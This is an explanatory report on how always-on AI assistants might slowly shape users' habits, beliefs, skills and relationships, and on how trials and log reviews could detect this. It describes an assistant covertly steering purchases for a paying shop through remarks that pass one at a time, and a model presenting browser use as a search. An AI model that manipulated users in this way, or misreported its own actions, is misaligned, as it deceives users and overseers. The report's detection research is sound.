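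*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses an older model of public opinion, in which people must receive a message before they can accept it. Suppose a conversation changes the minds of 21 in every 100 people who have it, as the open conversation in the eight-week trial roughly did. A campaign that can get only 3 in every 1,000 voters to have that conversation will then change fewer than one mind per thousand voters. The method can still be useful at this low reach because it is cheap. Simon cites an estimate from the same researchers that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning.

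So the disagreement is mostly about how often people will listen, and always-on assistants could change that more than a better argument would. A campaign's chatbot is unfamiliar to the people it talks to, but Ruth put the display in her own kitchen, hears it most mornings and has found it right about traffic. Her assistant has little trouble reaching her, but it still has to hold her attention, and it usually gets a few seconds rather than 14 minutes. That leaves little time to argue, but the assistant can mention one garage instead of another, or wait until she asks for advice and is ready to listen.

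Tadepalli explicitly excludes cases in which an AI system controls a platform and its recommendations. A household assistant that chooses what to mention is closer to those cases than to a campaign text. Failed election campaigns are therefore reasonable grounds for doubting that a kitchen display could change Ruth's view on taxes, but much weaker grounds for doubting that it could influence which products she considers or how well she thinks she sleeps.

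## Does long use change habits, skills and relationships?

Habits are easier to study than beliefs, because a tracker can record someone's steps for months without the person having to report anything. The closest evidence on unprompted interventions from worn devices therefore comes from attempts to get people to walk more.

### HeartSteps

HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests short bouts of activity to suit the user's situation, while a wristband counts steps. Its first trial, described in *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019), followed 44 adults for six weeks. Five times a day, at hours each person had chosen, the app sent or withheld a suggestion at random, so the researchers could compare half-hours with and without one. Some suggestions called for a walk of two to five minutes, and others for a minute or two of movement to break up sitting (Yu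 and Qian, 2024, *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*).

On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to the next half hour, a 14 percent increase that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Walking suggestions added 59 steps, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect.

The effects behind these averages declined steeply. At the start of the study, a suggestion of either kind added 167 steps and a walking suggestion added 271, which more than doubled the usual number. If both effects fell in a straight line, they would have reached zero after about 27 days. Yu and Qian found that each response was also short, starting about ten minutes after a suggestion and tapering off after about 40. People responded more on weekdays and when they had recently been sitting, which an always-on assistant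 could easily detect.

According to *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025), people were free to receive a suggestion at about 80 percent of the scheduled times, and the app sent one at 60 percent of those. That makes about 2.4 suggestions a day. If each one added 35 steps, people would walk 84 more steps a day, or roughly a minute more, assuming that nobody walked less later to compensate. At the initial rate of 167 steps per suggestion, they would walk about 400 more.

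Other trials also found an early effect. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity* reports a six-week trial with 93 students. At first, a message added 729 steps from one day to the next, but this effect declined. Atluri (2026), in *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity*, analysed six months of smartwatch messages to 108 people in cardiac rehabilitation. In the first 30 days, a message raised the next hour's steps by 17 percent among Fitbit users and by 10 percent among Apple Watch users, though the Apple Watch result could be due to chance. After that, the results differed between the two devices.

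Atluri also tested whether the messages' content and timing mattered. Using the person's name made no detectable difference, and neither the time of day nor the day of the week had a consistent effect. The system already fitted every message to the weather and the stage of rehabilitation, so these results don't show that tailoring is useless. But they do suggest that adding Ruth's name to the start of her watch's reminders would make little difference.

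All these people had joined a study of physical activity, so they presumably wanted to walk more, or at least didn't mind the reminders. An always-on assistant could time its prompts better and vary them more than these apps did. But it would also interrupt its user about traffic, shopping and the garage door, which could make each prompt to walk easier to ignore.

### What remains when the prompts stop

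Suppose Ruth walks 7,000 steps a day, and 7,500 once she has a watch that prompts her. If she still walks 7,400 after she takes the watch off, she has formed a habit. If she goes back to 7,000, the watch was an aid that helped only while she wore it. If she drops to 6,500, she has come to depend on it and is worse off than before she bought it. Her step count while she wears the watch can't distinguish these outcomes, because it is 7,500 in all three cases.

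Qian reanalysed the HeartSteps data to test whether suggestions in the first five weeks raised people's daily steps in the sixth. On average, one more suggestion raised daily steps by an estimated 69, but the data were compatible with anything from 107 fewer to 245 more. For a suggestion at the very beginning, the estimate was 344 more steps, with a range from 74 fewer to 761 more. Qian concludes that early suggestions may do more to form a habit than later ones.

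That conclusion is tentative at best, since both ranges include zero. The estimate of 344 also looks too large, because it implies that a suggestion that added 167 steps on the day it arrived added about twice as many on every day of the sixth week.

The average of 69 steps doesn't show that HeartSteps had no lasting effect either, because Qian measured what one more suggestion adds to an already busy schedule. In one of Qian's examples, a suggestion adds β steps by itself, but two suggestions in a row lose α steps because people tire of them. If the app sends a suggestion at each moment with probability p, then:

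- one more suggestion adds β − 2αp steps on average, because it may have a neighbour on either side
- the whole schedule adds βp − αp² steps per moment

With invented values of β = 100, α = 80 and p = 0.6, one more suggestion adds 4 steps, while the whole schedule adds about 31 steps per moment. A schedule of suggestions can therefore be useful even when one more suggestion adds almost nothing.

HeartSteps was still sending suggestions in the sixth week, so its data can't show what happens after they stop. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists trials of later versions that lasted six, nine and twelve months, each with between 59 and 79 people. These versions also learned from each person's responses when to send a suggestion, as an always-on assistant might. But under the protocol for a year-long trial, *Advancing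 Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, everyone gets the app after a one-week baseline, so the trial can show whether single prompts keep working but not whether people end the year more active than they would have been without the app.

Healthcare Purchasing News' *Mobile phone app designed to boost physical activity in women shows promise* describes a nine-month trial that took the app away from some of its users. One group of women only wore a tracker. The other two also got counselling and the app for three months, after which one group stopped using the app and the other kept it. During those three months, both app groups walked about 2,000 more steps a day than the tracker-only group. Much of the gain lasted through the next six months, and the women who kept the app did no better than those who stopped.

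This is the best evidence here that a few months of support can create a habit that lasts after the support ends. It doesn't show that the app created the habit, because the counselling may have been responsible for much of the change. The women also kept their trackers, so nobody tested whether the habit would last without any devices.

Language models may not add much to this kind of support. *Bloom* (2025) reports a four-week study of an activity app with a language-model coach. Participants walked about 1,680 more steps a day during the study than before it, but steps also rose in the comparison group, and the difference between the groups was not significant. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. People with the coach made more varied plans, averaging 3.8 kinds of activity, compared with 2.5 in the other group.

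### Right with help, no better without it

Skills can change differently from habits, because the assistant may do what its user would otherwise practise. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested this with fake news. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news pictures and their headlines were real, discussed each item with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and judged it again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

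People's accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points while they had the chatbot's help. When they started with the wrong answer, they changed it in 81 percent of conversations, and when they started with the right one, they almost always kept it.

Participants didn't get better at judging news themselves. At the start of the last session, before any help, their accuracy was 6.8 points lower than in the first, a drop that could be due to chance. On the new items that followed the conversations, it was 15.3 points lower, a statistically significant drop that came almost entirely from people mistaking fake items for real ones.

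Rani and colleagues warn that AI may degrade people's skill at judging news in the long run. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people learned nothing. If a month of use had eroded the skill, accuracy should also have dropped clearly at the start of the later sessions. The larger drop right after the conversations may reflect tiredness or a brief loss of vigilance, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The study also had no group that judged news for a month without AI, and the items changed from session to session, so the later ones may have been harder.

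People also agreed with the chatbot more often as the weeks passed. Measured by phrases such as "you're right", agreement rose from 23.0 percent in the first session to 28.5 percent in the last, though the paper elsewhere gives the first figure as 20.9 percent. Rani and colleagues see this as a sign of growing reliance. It may also have been sensible, because they had removed in advance the items that the system misjudged, so people had good reason to trust its advice. That trust would be a problem if people carried it over to an assistant that makes mistakes, but the study didn't test whether they do.

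About a quarter of the participants were sceptical of the chatbot at first but later said it had taught them to spot fake news. The group as a whole had not improved, so users' own reports are a poor measure of what they have learned.

The chatbot's manner may affect how much people learn. In an exploratory analysis, people who got more guiding questions did slightly worse on fake items during the conversation and better on new ones afterwards. This is only a correlation, and one of many that the researchers calculated. If it holds up, the maker of an assistant may have to choose between giving users the answers they prefer and asking questions that may help them later. Ruth would probably prefer the display to tell her that a picture is fake, and a system trained on her approval would learn to stop asking what she notices about the shadows.

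Always-on assistants could leave even less room for practice. Rani and colleagues made people commit to an answer before the chatbot responded, but glasses that label a picture as soon as the wearer looks at it would remove that step. Skilled workers may face the same problem. The paper cites a study in which doctors who had used AI to detect cancer became worse at detecting it without AI.

### Five days of advice about other people

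An assistant could affect its users' relationships by becoming the first place they go for advice. *Tailored to you* reports a trial in which Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss their relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Each conversation lasted 15 to 20 minutes and had a set topic, such as how to repair a strained relationship. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the chatbot. The ordinary version started afresh every day, the memory version received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and the survey version received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

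Over the five days, people felt closer to the chatbot, considered it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points from the first session to the last. Closeness rose at about the same rate in all three groups, so personalisation doesn't explain the increase.

The researchers plausibly attribute such changes to repeated exposure, but they randomised only the kind of chatbot each participant used, so there was no comparison group without one. People who spent five days discussing the same topics with a stranger, or writing about them alone, might also have come to like the exercise more.

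The most worrying result is that, by the end, people felt more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Over the week, comfort with asking other people fell in the ordinary and memory groups, while comfort with asking friends and experts held steady in the survey group. Again, without a group that used no AI, we can't be sure that the chatbot caused the fall. The difference between the groups is better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to them. The survey group ended 0.30 points above the ordinary group in comfort with asking experts and 0.25 points above it for friends, though the gap for friends narrowly missed statistical significance.

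The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems obviously mechanical, while one that recalls yesterday's conversation seems more human and can more easily replace a human adviser. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why comfort also fell with the ordinary chatbot, which remembered nothing.

Memory did seem to affect how much people revealed. The number of personal details people shared grew faster in the memory group, but again this didn't show in self-reports, where that group reported sharing no more than the others did. The analysis was exploratory, so another trial would need to confirm the finding.

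After the first session, people were less willing to take advice from either personalised version than from the ordinary chatbot. The memory version had no memories to use yet, so the cause was probably its instructions on how to personalise. This complicates every comparison in the trial, because the versions differed in their instructions as well as in the information they had about users.

Ruth's assistant would be like the memory version, except that it could learn about a quarrel with her sister by overhearing it. Nobody asked these participants how they would feel about advice based on a conversation they hadn't chosen to share. They had also agreed to talk about relationships every day, whereas a kitchen display mostly deals with practical matters.

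Longer studies have mixed results. A three-week study by Ibrahim and co-authors, cited in *Tailored to you*, linked using flattering AI to lower satisfaction with human company. The revised analysis of a four-week trial by Fang and co-authors found no detectable effect of the AI versions they compared. Another randomised trial, described in *Tailored to you*, found that how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users affected how attached they became. Giving the chatbot access to earlier chats led people to see it more as a friend than a tool, but had no detectable effect on their social or emotional health.

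People may also carry their way of relating to one AI over to another. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 users of AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, participants saw the chatbot differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. A maker that presents its speaker as a household tool therefore can't assume that everyone will treat it as one. Because the participants already had AI companions, the result is weak evidence about someone like Ruth, who doesn't.

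### A year later

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up a 2024 experiment. In that experiment, one group talked to an AI system about topics such as stress and personal struggles for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, while the other group carried on as usual. The first group became more attached to the AI, but neither group became measurably more dependent on it.

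A year later, 114 of the original 149 people answered another survey, and the two groups no longer differed detectably in dependence, loneliness or attitudes to AI. This result is reassuring about a brief period of assigned use, but it is weaker evidence about people who never stop using the assistant. With 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the comparison would also often miss a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation.

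Suh and colleagues also measured problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life. It was uncommon, with an average score of 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5 and only seven people above the midpoint. People who had said a year earlier that they used AI to escape their problems or for company scored about half a point higher than those who hadn't.

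Problematic use was more closely related to what people used AI for than to how often they used it. In a statistical model of the link between earlier motives and later problems, using AI to manage feelings or difficulties accounted for about three times as much of the link as frequency of use did. Hours of use could therefore be a poor warning sign for always-on devices, since someone may speak to a kitchen display about timers forty times a day without any trouble.

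None of this shows that emotional use causes problems. Suh and colleagues measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, and the two scales overlap because turning to AI to relieve anxiety counts as a sign of problematic use. The researchers did not measure problematic use at the start, so some people may already have had the problem. Those who dropped out were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have reported a mental-health condition, so the survey may have missed some of the people at greatest risk.

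Motives and problems can also reinforce each other. Li and colleagues point out that if someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both. They also cite studies in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. Talking to her display may do Ruth good on evenings when she would otherwise have talked to nobody, but it may do her some harm if it replaces a phone call to her sister. The device's log would look the same in both cases.

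### When it is fine to need the device

An assistant can be worth having even if it leaves no lasting change. If a watch reminds Ruth to take a tablet every evening and she would otherwise forget, it helps her each evening she takes the tablet. She may go back to forgetting once the watch breaks, but she is no worse off than before she owned it. Most reminders are probably aids of this kind, as HeartSteps was for anyone who wanted a prompt to stand up.

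Relying on an assistant becomes a problem when it replaces something that worked. Perhaps Ruth kept her tablets beside the kettle as a reminder and stopped when she got the watch. It also matters whether she will need the skill when the assistant is absent or wrong. She can safely let it remember the shopping, because a missing item is obvious by dinner time. Letting it judge whether a message or picture is genuine is riskier, because she may not notice its mistakes.

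The fading effect of prompts creates another problem. When Ruth stops responding to reminders to walk, an algorithm that weighs her irritation against her steps might learn to send fewer. An algorithm that counts only steps would try whatever still works, such as more frequent reminders or a comparison with her sister. That could increase her step count, and it would count as a success in the trials of prompts unless they also measured what Ruth thought of it.

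The maker's interests don't always favour a lasting habit either. In the nine-month trial, women who stopped using the app after three months did as well as those who kept it. That is an excellent result for users, but it gives them no reason to keep paying a company that sells a monthly subscription.

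## How could slow influence be detected in real users?

Suppose Ruth has had her kitchen display for a year. She walks less than she used to, always buys the same coffee and thinks of herself as a bad sleeper. Comparing her with how she was before she bought the display wouldn't be enough to show whether it had anything to do with this, because her life also changed in other ways. Her commute got longer, the winter was wet and her sister moved away, and any of these could explain the walking. Comparing her with people who never bought a display doesn't help much either, because people who choose such a device probably differ from those who don't.

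Averages over all users can mislead in the same way. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 apparently new users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot over six months of 2024. Individual users changed little. The group as a whole moved towards more complex messages and tasks, and its changes were about three times as large as those within individuals, mainly because people who joined later differed from those who joined earlier. The group trend could be mistaken for individual learning. Heavy users also behaved differently from light users from the start.

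Researchers may detect a clear trend without being able to tell what caused it. Sharma and colleagues examined a year of conversations that Claude users had rated and found that the share with potential for disempowerment rose over time, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the rise took months. More vulnerable people may have started rating conversations, or people may have become more willing to talk about their troubles.

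Asking Ruth how independent she feels isn't conclusive either, because her sense of what is normal may have changed. She might sincerely rate her independence at 7 out of 10 in both January and December, even though by December she asks the display about things she used to decide alone. It's safer to ask about specific actions, such as how many garages she called before she chose one.

### Holdout groups

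A holdout group is a set of users randomly chosen not to receive a feature. A company could switch off shopping suggestions in 2 percent of households for a year and compare them with the rest. A difference too large to be chance would come from the suggestions. This measures the effect of one feature on people who already own the device. To measure the effect of the device itself, the company would have to randomise who gets one, for example by drawing lots among people on a waiting list.

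Companies already have the software to run experiments that could detect slow influence. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, but a typical one lasts between three days and three months. Long tests have drawbacks because engineers have to maintain two versions of the product and some users go without an improvement. *SQR* (2018), a guide to releasing new features, says that most long holdouts, in which some users don't get a new feature, ended without anyone learning anything. It advises companies to run them only with a clear objective, such as when they strongly believe that users will respond differently over time, as they would with slow influence.

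Short tests usually get the direction of an effect right. Netflix found that it would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months in 95 percent of 200 experiments. But the experts named exceptions, including changes to the quality of content and aggressive attempts to make money. When Facebook weakened its quality filters for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. When it sent people only relevant notifications in another test, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. A display that interrupts less might also look worse in a two-week test than it would after a year.

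These tests mostly measured activity and revenue. A company could withhold shopping suggestions for a year and learn only how much they increase sales, unless it also asked people what they believe and want. The software may also change during the test, so the result would describe a series of versions rather than any one of them.

### How many people it takes

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. With two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

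n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 guards against false alarms and the 0.84 against missed effects. The 2 is there because chance affects both groups.

A study needs about 121 people per group to detect an effect as large as that of the open conversation in the eight-week trial by Kalla and two co-authors (0.36), and about 13,600 per group to detect one as small as that of the covert argument (0.034). The covert effect is about 10.6 times smaller, and the required sample size grows with the square of that ratio, so the test needs about 112 times as many people.

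Asking people the same question before the test greatly reduces the number of people needed. If the earlier and later answers correlate at r, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r². With r = 0.8 the factor is 0.36, which cuts the requirement from 13,600 people per group to about 4,900. The trial had 3,160 people in three groups. If the groups were equal and the answers correlated at 0.8, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.07 or more, twice the effect it found. Amazon could easily find 4,900 people per group among its Alexa users, but a university would need a large grant.

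No such test would reveal the change in Ruth. Suppose people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25. An effect of 0.034 standard deviations is then less than one point. Even if first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, a person's second answer typically differs by about 15 points from the prediction based on their first, because of the news, their mood or how they read the question. In a group of 4,900, these differences mostly cancel out, so the average is typically off by about 0.2 points. Among a million users, a shift of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question would be a net change of 10,000 answers, but nobody could tell which users had changed their answers because of the assistant.

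The average of 0.034 could come from an effect of 0.34 on one user in ten. If so, and if researchers knew in advance who those users were likely to be, such as people living alone, they would need only about 136 of them per group. To find that many, they would have to screen about 1,360 people per group, a tenth of the original number. They would have to choose the subgroup beforehand, because Li and colleagues warn that poorly designed subgroup analyses produce unreliable findings.

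### From eight weeks to two years

An assistant's effect over two years depends almost entirely on how much of the change from each eight-week period carries over into the next, so multiplying the result of one eight-week test by 13 isn't a reliable way to estimate it.

| Assumption | Effect after two years, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Every eight weeks adds another 0.034 | 0.44 |
| Each period adds 20 percent less than the one before | 0.16 |
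| Each period adds 0.034, but opinions drift back by 3 percent a day | 0.04 |

The value in the first row is larger than the effect of the open conversation, while the value in the last row is barely larger than the effect after eight weeks. The 3 percent fading rate comes from the one-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues. At that rate, less than a fifth of an effect survives eight weeks, so nearly all of the old influence is gone by the end of the next period. The 20 percent in the second row is an invented figure.

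Extrapolation also multiplies the error. On the same assumptions about group size and correlation, the eight-week estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. Multiplying by 13 increases that margin to about 0.65, which is larger than the estimate of 0.44.

Effects on real platforms have sometimes shrunk over time and sometimes grown. A badge feature at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7 percent at first but by only 2.5 percent later. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a rule for predicting long-term effects may fail on a different kind of change, so a rule learned from notifications might give wrong predictions for rankings. They conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.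 For an assistant, it would make sense to measure the holdout group several times during the experiment to see whether the effect is growing or levelling off.

### Randomising each prompt

A holdout compares people, whereas a micro-randomised trial, such as the first HeartSteps study, compares moments within each person's use of an app, which decides at random whether to send a prompt. *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (Liao, Klasnja and colleagues, 2015) calculates how many people that study would need. With five moments a day for 42 days, the app randomises each person up to 210 times.

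By one calculation, 42 people would be enough to detect an average effect of 0.10 standard deviations if they could receive a prompt half of the time. A single comparison between two groups would need about 1,570 people in each group. The smaller study needs so few because it compares each person with themselves many times and assumes that the effect changes smoothly from day to day.

This design suits always-on assistants because they already decide many times a day whether to speak. A company could test whether Ruth buys more when a suggestion comes late in the evening, or walks more when the assistant mentions her sister. University researchers could run similar tests with their own app, as the HeartSteps team did.

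The design is much worse at detecting slow influence. Suppose that in week one Ruth takes 300 steps in the hour after an unprompted moment and 360 in the hour after a prompt. By week ten, the figures are 400 and 410. The measured effect has dropped from 60 steps to 10, as if the prompts were wearing off, but she walks more in both cases. The prompts may have built a habit, or she may be walking more because spring has arrived. A lasting change affects both figures, so subtracting one from the other removes it.

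The people being compared also change over time. HeartSteps didn't send suggestions to people who were already walking, and anyone could silence them for 4, 8 or 12 hours. Liao and colleagues note that some people may later be unavailable because they have formed a habit, and others because they are fed up. A decline over time may therefore partly reflect who is still available. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* presents these trials as a complement to ordinary trials, which measure more distant outcomes. A company could combine the two by randomising prompts for most users and sending none to a holdout group.

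### Taking the assistant away

Researchers can test whether people have come to depend on the device by withdrawing the assistant, or one of its features, for some weeks. They should choose at random who loses access and when, so that they don't mistake a seasonal change for an effect of the withdrawal. The nine-month walking trial used a version of this design.

However, finding no change after withdrawal is ambiguous. If Ruth still thinks she is a bad sleeper a month after she stops wearing her watch, the watch may never have influenced her, or it may have convinced her for good. Only a comparison with people who never received its sleep reports could distinguish the two. Withdrawal is therefore better for detecting dependence than for detecting lasting changes in belief.

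Outside researchers can study slow influence without the maker's help by paying owners to unplug their speakers. The study has to last more than a few days, because at first it will mostly measure annoyance at losing a convenience. People who agree to give up the device may also be the least attached to it, and nobody should withdraw a reminder to take heart medication for an experiment.

### A trial with one person

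Ruth can also run a trial on herself. Each Sunday she tosses a coin to decide whether evening suggestions will be on or off that week, and after some months she compares the weeks with suggestions to the weeks without. Of these methods, only this one is designed to show how a feature affects her in particular. She needs to be able to turn the feature on and off and to access her own data.

It can detect only large effects. Suppose her steps vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 2,000. By the same formula, detecting a difference of 1,000 steps takes about 63 days of each kind, or four months in total. A difference of 500 steps takes more than 16 months. The real figures would be higher, because the formula treats each day as independent, and bad weather can affect several days in a row.

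Slow influence also carries over from one week to the next. If the effect of a week's suggestions fades by 3 percent a day, 81 percent of it remains after a week without them. Weeks with and without suggestions would then look nearly the same, even if the suggestions had changed her a great deal. She also knows which weeks are which, and may try harder when the suggestions are off. The method works better for effects that come and go quickly, such as any sleep she loses because of late suggestions.

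### Reviewing the logs

Companies can also search their records for signs of influence without changing anyone's experience. Sharma and colleagues used a fast model to discard irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one to grade the rest and then describe what had happened in them. Software then grouped similar descriptions and a model summarised each group, so the analysts could study patterns without reading people's conversations.

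More than 95 percent of the grades were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, a lenient standard that counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The first step kept almost 90 percent of the conversations that mattered. The base-rate problem applies here too. If severe potential for distorted beliefs occurs in one conversation in 1,300, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 will produce more false cases than real ones.

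The bigger problem for detecting slow influence is that privacy rules restricted the study to single conversations. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the study had to use rated conversations to track the trend over the year. If an assistant shifted someone's views through 200 harmless-looking remarks, a reviewer who saw them one at a time would have nothing to flag.

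*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) followed the same users and counted, for each person and week, how often a companion chatbot responded in a particular way to a particular user state. The chatbot probed less as the weeks went on, while the users' vulnerability did not detectably change. This suggests that the decline came from the chatbot's behaviour rather than from a different mix of user states.

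Detecting a change in the user is harder. *HorizonBench* (2026) points out that natural conversations don't reveal people's underlying preferences, so we can't tell when or why those preferences changed. If Ruth stops asking about footpaths, she may have lost interest, hurt her knee or learned the paths. An always-on assistant might also have her step count, which would help. But its records may be less complete than a chatbot's. If an Apple Watch wearer has the watch's summaries deleted automatically, a reviewer couldn't use them to compare March with September.

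### What to measure, and in whom

Steps, purchases and bedtimes are easy to record, but they reveal little about beliefs. Mitchell and colleagues recommend established questionnaires about things such as dependence, values and wellbeing. Some researchers instead have a model estimate the answers from what a person writes. Mitchell and colleagues consider these estimates weak approximations, and note that someone who never mentions a problem may still have it.

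Researchers should also measure the range of options people consider, for example by counting how many brands Ruth buys in a year or how many people she asks before a big decision. A falling number isn't necessarily bad, because someone who has found a good garage can stop looking. Li and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether users understood the purpose of a recommendation, considered real alternatives and could decline it. A company could also measure how easy a feature is to stop using by recording how many people try to switch it off, how many succeed, and how many switch it back on within a week. It should choose its main measure in advance, because 20 independent measures, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, would produce one false alarm on average.

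Influence can also spread to people without the feature. If Ruth is in the holdout group but her sister isn't, Ruth may hear the assistant's views from her sister. The two groups then become more alike, so the test understates the effect. If the holdout group received half of the influence this way, the measured difference would halve, and detecting it would take four times as many people. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one participant's treatment doesn't affect other participants. This assumption would fail if an app encouraged participants to support each other.

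With a shared speaker, the company would have to randomise whole households, which takes more people because members of a household tend to have similar opinions. If each household has three people whose opinions correlate at 0.3, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.6, from 13,600 people per group to about 21,800. This design would still miss influence on neighbours and colleagues.

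### Detecting more while collecting less

The easiest way to find slow influence would be to keep everything the device records for years, but a company could use the same history to influence people more effectively. Li and colleagues warn that the search for harmful patterns must not justify unlimited surveillance, and they want the design to include limits on collection and retention. Even careful processing leaves some privacy risk. *Clio* (2024), which describes the analysis tool behind the Claude study, acknowledges that identifying details could slip through several stages of filtering. Summaries could also expose sensitive facts about a community without naming anyone in it.

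The conflict is less severe for experiments than for log reviews. In a holdout test, researchers need to know which group Ruth was in, her answers to a few questions before and after, and perhaps how many purchases she made, but not why she changed. Log reviewers have to search through her conversations because they have no comparison group.

Companies can hide individual answers as well. Mitchell and colleagues mention local differential privacy, in which a device adds random noise to data before sending it. For example, the display could send Ruth's true yes-or-no answer half of the time and the result of a coin toss otherwise. The company couldn't tell whether her "yes" was real, but it could estimate the true share across all users by correcting for the coin tosses. If opinion is about evenly split, this takes four times as many people to reach the same accuracy as without the noise.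 A company with millions of users can recruit that many people more easily than a university can.

### What outside researchers can obtain

Mitchell and colleagues note that AI companies own most long-term records of people using AI. Outsiders can't withhold a feature from a random sample of Alexa owners, and they usually can't see the results when Amazon does. Hicke and Tomlinson had access to Copilot's records because they did the work at Microsoft Research, but they couldn't release the data.

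Public collections of conversations are a poor substitute. Hicke and Tomlinson also examined WildChat, a public set of 4.8 million conversations from people who shared their data in return for free access to a chatbot. Expert users were heavily overrepresented, and much of the later data looked like automated requests. The collection identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, so it is hard to follow one person over time. It also contains only typed chats, so it has no examples of an assistant speaking unprompted in someone's home.

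Researchers can also ask users to donate their own records. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed logs from people who in some cases had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. This is only a correlation, since people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to send or receive such messages. But the logs covered hundreds of conversations with the same person, which researchers could not track in the much larger Claude study. Donated recordings from a kitchen would be harder to use, because they would include guests who never agreed to take part.

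Outsiders who want causal evidence have to run their own experiments. The eight-week trial used a custom-built chatbot, and a similar team could lend smart speakers to randomly chosen households or write its own software for a pair of glasses. The team could then choose which suggestions people receive and ask them the same questions repeatedly for a year. But it would be testing either its own assistant or a commercial one whose software could change halfway through. It would also struggle to recruit the thousands of households needed to detect an effect as small as 0.034.

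## How can tests built for single conversations cover months of use?

Holdout groups and withdrawal tests detect slow influence only after people have lived with an assistant for months. Detecting it before release would be better, but in most pre-release tests, a tester types a prompt, the model answers, and a person or another model grades the answer. This suits a chatbot that might give dangerous instructions much better than a kitchen display that speaks without a prompt and remembers what happened yesterday.

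### Eleven faults a year

Suppose the display makes 30 unprompted remarks a day, or 10,950 a year. If one remark in 1,000 is faulty, for example because it reveals a birthday present, Ruth will hear roughly 11 faulty ones a year.

A modest test would probably miss this. Suppose a tester checks 300 remarks and finds no faults. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. The test therefore rules out only rates above about 1 percent, and a rate of 1 percent would mean 110 faulty remarks a year. An assistant with a fault rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass about three times out of four.

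As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such tests, and ruling out one failure per user per year takes about 33,000.

A large company can run that many tests by reusing records of past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations. Their forecasts of how often a model would misbehave after release were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21, for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

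Even this method misses rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. If a million displays each made 30 remarks a day, a failure that rare would occur about three times a day.

The method also regenerates only one reply, so it can't show how a user and an assistant change each other. Simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, but those forecasts were about misbehaviour that a grader can recognise in a single reply, such as lying about the use of a tool.

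### Remarks that pass one at a time

An assistant can influence someone slowly without making any faulty remarks. Suppose an online shop agrees to pay the maker of Ruth's display for each sale, and the display starts to suggest the shop's products somewhat more often. Every price it quotes is correct and every product is decent, so a grader who sees one suggestion at a time would find nothing to flag, and neither would a log reviewer.

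Li and colleagues call underestimating harms that depend on a history of use "trajectory neglect". One form is concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because no reply in a sample was unacceptable. Longer test conversations don't solve this if the grader still labels only the final answer.

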